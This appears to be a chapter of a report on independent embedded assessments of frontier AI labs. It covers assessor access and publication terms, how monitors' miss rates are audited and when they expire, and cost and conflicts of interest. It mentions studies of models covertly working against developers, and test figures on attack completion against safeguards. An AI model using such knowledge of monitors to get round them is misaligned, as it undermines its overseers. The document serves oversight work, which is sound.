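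Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Assessors in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need permission to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have different tasks:

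| Assessor | What it examines | Type of assessment |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors may have missed | Model, with some evidence about the monitors |
| METR, in a second assessment under preliminary agreement | OpenAI's monitors | Safety component |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it | Model and safety component |
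| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Company's testing procedures |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Model |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. This task is unusual because Transluce audits the tests rather than what they measure. A good result on a poor evaluation would mean little, so the review affects how much anyone should trust OpenAI's published scores.

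OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the assessment team's members and chooses which staff they may speak to. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

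Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

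HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, quotes a researcher's complaint that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

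How much these restrictions matter depends on what the assessor wants to find out. To measure a monitor's miss rate, METR needs the monitor, its records and the freedom to create new cases, but not necessarily the company's chat. To learn which failures the company has already seen and left out of its reports, an assessor needs to talk to staff, and staff have to feel free to answer. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

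All of these arrangements are voluntary. AISI wants to help develop best practice that could later inform technical standards, but says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements. Illinois's SB 315, however, requires audits from 2028. If the auditors only confirm that a company followed its own procedures, the audits won't measure how many dangers its safeguards miss.

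### When an assessment expires

An assessment describes one version of a system in one set of conditions. Different changes invalidate different parts of the evidence:

| What changes | What may still be valid | What the assessor has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | The recorded scores and labels, from which the assessor can calculate the new miss rate | The system test, because the number of stops changes |
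| Fallback | The audit of the estimator | The system test |
| Policy | The estimator's scores on the old cases | The system test, and an audit on situations that the new policy gets into |
| Risk estimator | The labelled cases, if the developers have not tuned the estimator on them | The scores and the system test |
| Sensor | The list of hazards | Almost everything, because the estimator receives different inputs |

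This is another reason to keep raw scores. If the assessor recorded only alarms, even a small change to the threshold would require a new audit.

In a language-model agent, the policy is the model. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, the 6.3% attack completion rate it found would have greatly underestimated GPT-6 Astra's, which was more than four times as high. After such an update, unchanged classifiers would receive a far larger number of dangerous actions.

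Some assessments are scheduled by date instead of by model release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies rather than individual models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically. This suits questions about how a company monitors its agents, since those practices may outlast several models. But a model released a month after the report could have a weakness that nobody has assessed. An assessor can reduce this problem by recording the exact version tested and listing the changes that would invalidate the assessment.

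A test can also stop being useful. TRT Haber reports that AISI had planned to use its simulated network for several months, but the models defeated it the first time AISI tried them. A test that every new model passes cannot show which is more capable. Similarly, a set of labelled cases loses its value as a test once the developers have used the failures it revealed to retrain the estimator.

### Cost, secrecy and payment

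Frequent updates make independent assessment expensive. Each 5% bound on the miss rate requires 59 new dangerous cases, so a company that updated its robot every week would need 3,068 cases a year. It could save money by running old cases after minor updates, which would catch many new faults, and keeping unseen cases for releases that need a new bound. The graded approach of IEC 61508 also helps because it reserves the most independent assessors for the most dangerous functions.

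Staff time may be a tighter limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI laboratory because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident supports his argument. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers who carried it out had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. Six people could still thoroughly test one monitor, which is a reason to give small teams a specific component rather than a whole company.

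Companies also have legitimate secrets. Anthropic points out that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A detailed list of the attacks that a safeguard misses would help an attacker, for example, but assessors can usually publish the miss rate, the method and the number of cases without describing the attacks. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before the findings are published. That is reasonable if the delay has a fixed limit, but without one, a company could postpone an embarrassing result indefinitely.

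Payment is harder to deal with. Anthropic funds Accenture's work as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that funding standards are not settled and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

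In engineering too, the company being assessed often pays the assessor. This gives the assessor a reason to be lenient on matters of judgement, such as whether a near miss counts as a failure, though it does not make a finding false. An assessor who publishes the hazard, the threshold and the pass mark before seeing any results has fewer such decisions to make. The company should also have to commit to the fee and to publication before the test begins, so that it cannot withhold either after a bad result.
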